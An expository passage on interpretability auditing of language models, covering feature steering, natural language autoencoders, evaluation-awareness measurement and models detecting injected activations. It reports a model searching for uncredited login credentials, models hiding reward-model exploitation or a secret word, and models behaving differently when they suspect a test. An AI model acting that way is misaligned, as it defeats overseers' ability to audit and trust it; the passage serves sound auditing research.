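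Testing a feature at only one steering strength can be misleading, as a feature for "unsafe and risky code" shows. In one transcript, the model searched for login credentials it had not been given. Subtracting the feature made it work by ordinary means, while adding a moderate amount made it refuse the task. In some other transcripts, moderate steering increased the bad behaviour and stronger steering suppressed it. Anthropic attributes this to the feature representing both the risky act and a negative judgement of it. A researcher could not tell from the feature's activation alone whether the model was about to break a rule or refuse.

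### Putting activations into words

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe activations in ordinary English instead of using a sparse autoencoder's fixed dictionary. An NLA consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study:

1. The *verbaliser* receives one activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a short description of it.
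2. The *reconstructor* reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation.

Training rewards the verbaliser when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

Always guessing the mean activation scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

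This objective doesn't require the description to be true. When the two models started as plain copies, the verbaliser produced nonsense, so the researchers first trained both on Claude's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. The finished NLAs still produce unsupported details and might, for example, name a particular Korean king when the text mentions only his dynasty. The researchers therefore look for themes that recur across several tokens and then check them with other methods.

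### Checking the explanations

The Claude Opus 4.6 audit includes several such checks. An early version of the model sometimes replied in Russian to English prompts, and the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data and found examples that paired a translated English prompt with an untranslated reply. In another case, a rigged calculator returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer beforehand, and a separate analysis of how its internal features influenced the reply supported this.

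Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used the descriptions to steer behaviour. In a toy test, the system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description, rebuilt an activation from both the original and edited descriptions, and added the difference to the model's activations. The model then gave odd numbers more often than with a random vector. This is better evidence than a plausible description, because behaviour changed in the direction the edit implied.

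It is harder to check whether the model suspects a test without saying so, because nobody can observe its beliefs directly. The researchers read descriptions of 50 random tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if any description mentioned an evaluation. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, no reply mentioned a test. They flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions. The measure rose when they steered the model towards awareness of being tested and fell when they steered it away. It also tended to fall when they made the prompts more realistic.

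*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) accepts that these checks show that some internal state tracks the difference between evaluation and deployment. That state could be a response to exam-like formatting rather than a belief about being tested. The percentages also depend on how many tokens the researchers read, because each extra token is another chance for a false flag. If each harmless token had an independent 0.1% chance of a false flag, reading 50 per transcript would wrongly flag about 5% of transcripts.

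A test on a deliberately misaligned model provides firmer ground truth. Researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented study, which listed biases in the systems that score a model's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit those biases and hide that it was doing so. An AI agent had to find the cause of the model's behaviour. With an NLA, the agent could succeed without access to the training data, while sparse autoencoders did not reliably help.

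The researchers made the test easier by choosing a layer where earlier work had found a feature for these biases. An NLA at a later layer never mentioned the general concept, and an auditor who doesn't know what is wrong with a model won't know which layer to choose. The NLA also helped the agent more with explaining the odd behaviours than with finding additional ones.

### NLAs for open models

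The team released training code and NLAs for models including Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B, listed in kitft's *NLA Models*. The model card for the Qwen2.5-7B version, kitft's *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*, gives an FVE of 0.752 on its training data. This is as good as the Claude versions, but it is weak evidence that the descriptions are true.

*How robust are natural language autoencoders?* trains new natural language autoencoders (NLAs) on Qwen2.5-7B, using the released code and a fifth of the documents. One NLA started from Claude's normal summaries, and another from summaries Claude was asked to make false. A judge model then checked the NLAs' claims against the text.

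| NLA | FVE | Claims that fit the text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.61 | 64% for themes, 28% for names, 24% for details |
| Qwen2.5-7B, normal start | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, false start | 0.68 | 0.7% |

The Opus figures come from different texts and a different judge, so the comparison with Qwen is rough. It is more worrying that the two Qwen NLAs rebuilt activations almost equally well even though nearly everything the second one wrote was false. One likely reason is that both usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and that word may be enough to rebuild much of the activation.

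Inaccurate descriptions from natural language autoencoders (NLAs) can still contain useful information. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) asked Qwen3-8B to guess facts such as an essay writer's native language. The model was nearly always more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of a few activations than when it read the essay itself. They also found that long training could make NLAs worse at some auditing tasks even as reconstruction improved. A short final stage that rewarded true claims made the descriptions substantially more accurate.

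Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, studied four models from three families. They applied natural language autoencoders (NLAs) to the difference in activations between a model trained to hide a secret word and its original version, and recovered the word in most cases. NLAs did worse at predicting behaviour. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), clues from an NLA predicted, with an AUROC of 0.60, whether editing a prompt would change Gemma-3-27B's behaviour. A predictor that read only the transcript reached 0.77, and adding the NLA clues raised that score by 0.001.

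Researchers can therefore use the open versions to choose what to investigate, but the individual claims in their outputs seem less reliable than those from the Opus 4.6 NLA, which also need checking.

### When a model notices the intervention

Steering experiments usually assume that the model responds to the added concept, not to the editing of its activations. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) gives a reason to question this. The researchers told models that they might inject a "thought", added a direction for a concept such as bread in some trials, and asked whether the model detected anything. Gemma3-27B and Qwen3-235B detected a moderate share of the injections, and with the standard prompt they never reported one that wasn't there.

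The ability to detect injections seems to come from post-training. Gemma's base model, which had no post-training, reported an injection about 40% of the time whether or not there was one. In the chat model, the researchers traced detection to early features that respond to unusual activations. These early features suppress later ones that otherwise make the model answer "No".

At a lower steering strength, removing the refusal direction raised Gemma's detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% and its false-report rate from 0% to 7.3%. A chat model that reports no edit may therefore still have registered one internally.

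If a model treats an edit as a sign that it is in an experiment, it may behave more carefully, causing an audit of evaluation awareness to underestimate misbehaviour. Subtracting a direction, as the audits do, doesn't necessarily prevent the model from detecting the edit. When the researchers steered Gemma along the difference between pairs of easily detected concepts, it detected both the direction and its opposite in 23% of pairs.

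Random controls only partly solve this, because models detect some directions far more often than others. Auditors would need controls that the model detects as often as the directions being tested. The risk is probably smaller in practice than in these experiments, since models detected injections less reliably when the prompt didn't mention them. Suppressing test-related directions in Sonnet 4.5 also made it mention tests less, so any suspicion the intervention raised did not outweigh its intended effect.

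### Access and replication

Researchers experimenting on small models rarely have access to the kind of material used in these audits. Anthropic's researchers could compare snapshots from a single training run, study misbehaviour in real coding sessions, and trace a strange reply to faulty training data. Their results show that steering can reveal behaviour that ordinary tests of a frontier model miss, but not how often this would happen in models from other developers, which may have different internal representations of being tested.

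Outsiders can't rerun the steering, because they lack the weights and often the exact model snapshot. They also can't see how many transcripts the auditors examined before choosing the published examples, or check whether a feature's label fits all the text that activates it. Even behaviour that can be tested without access to activations can be hard to reproduce. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that their even-number experiment did not seem to replicate on Anthropic's public service.

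Researchers can test the methods on open models instead. *Tim Hua's Shortform* describes a project similar to the Sonnet 4.5 audit that uses models trained to act differently when they are being evaluated. Researchers know what behaviour the steering should reveal in these models and can measure how much of it they recover.
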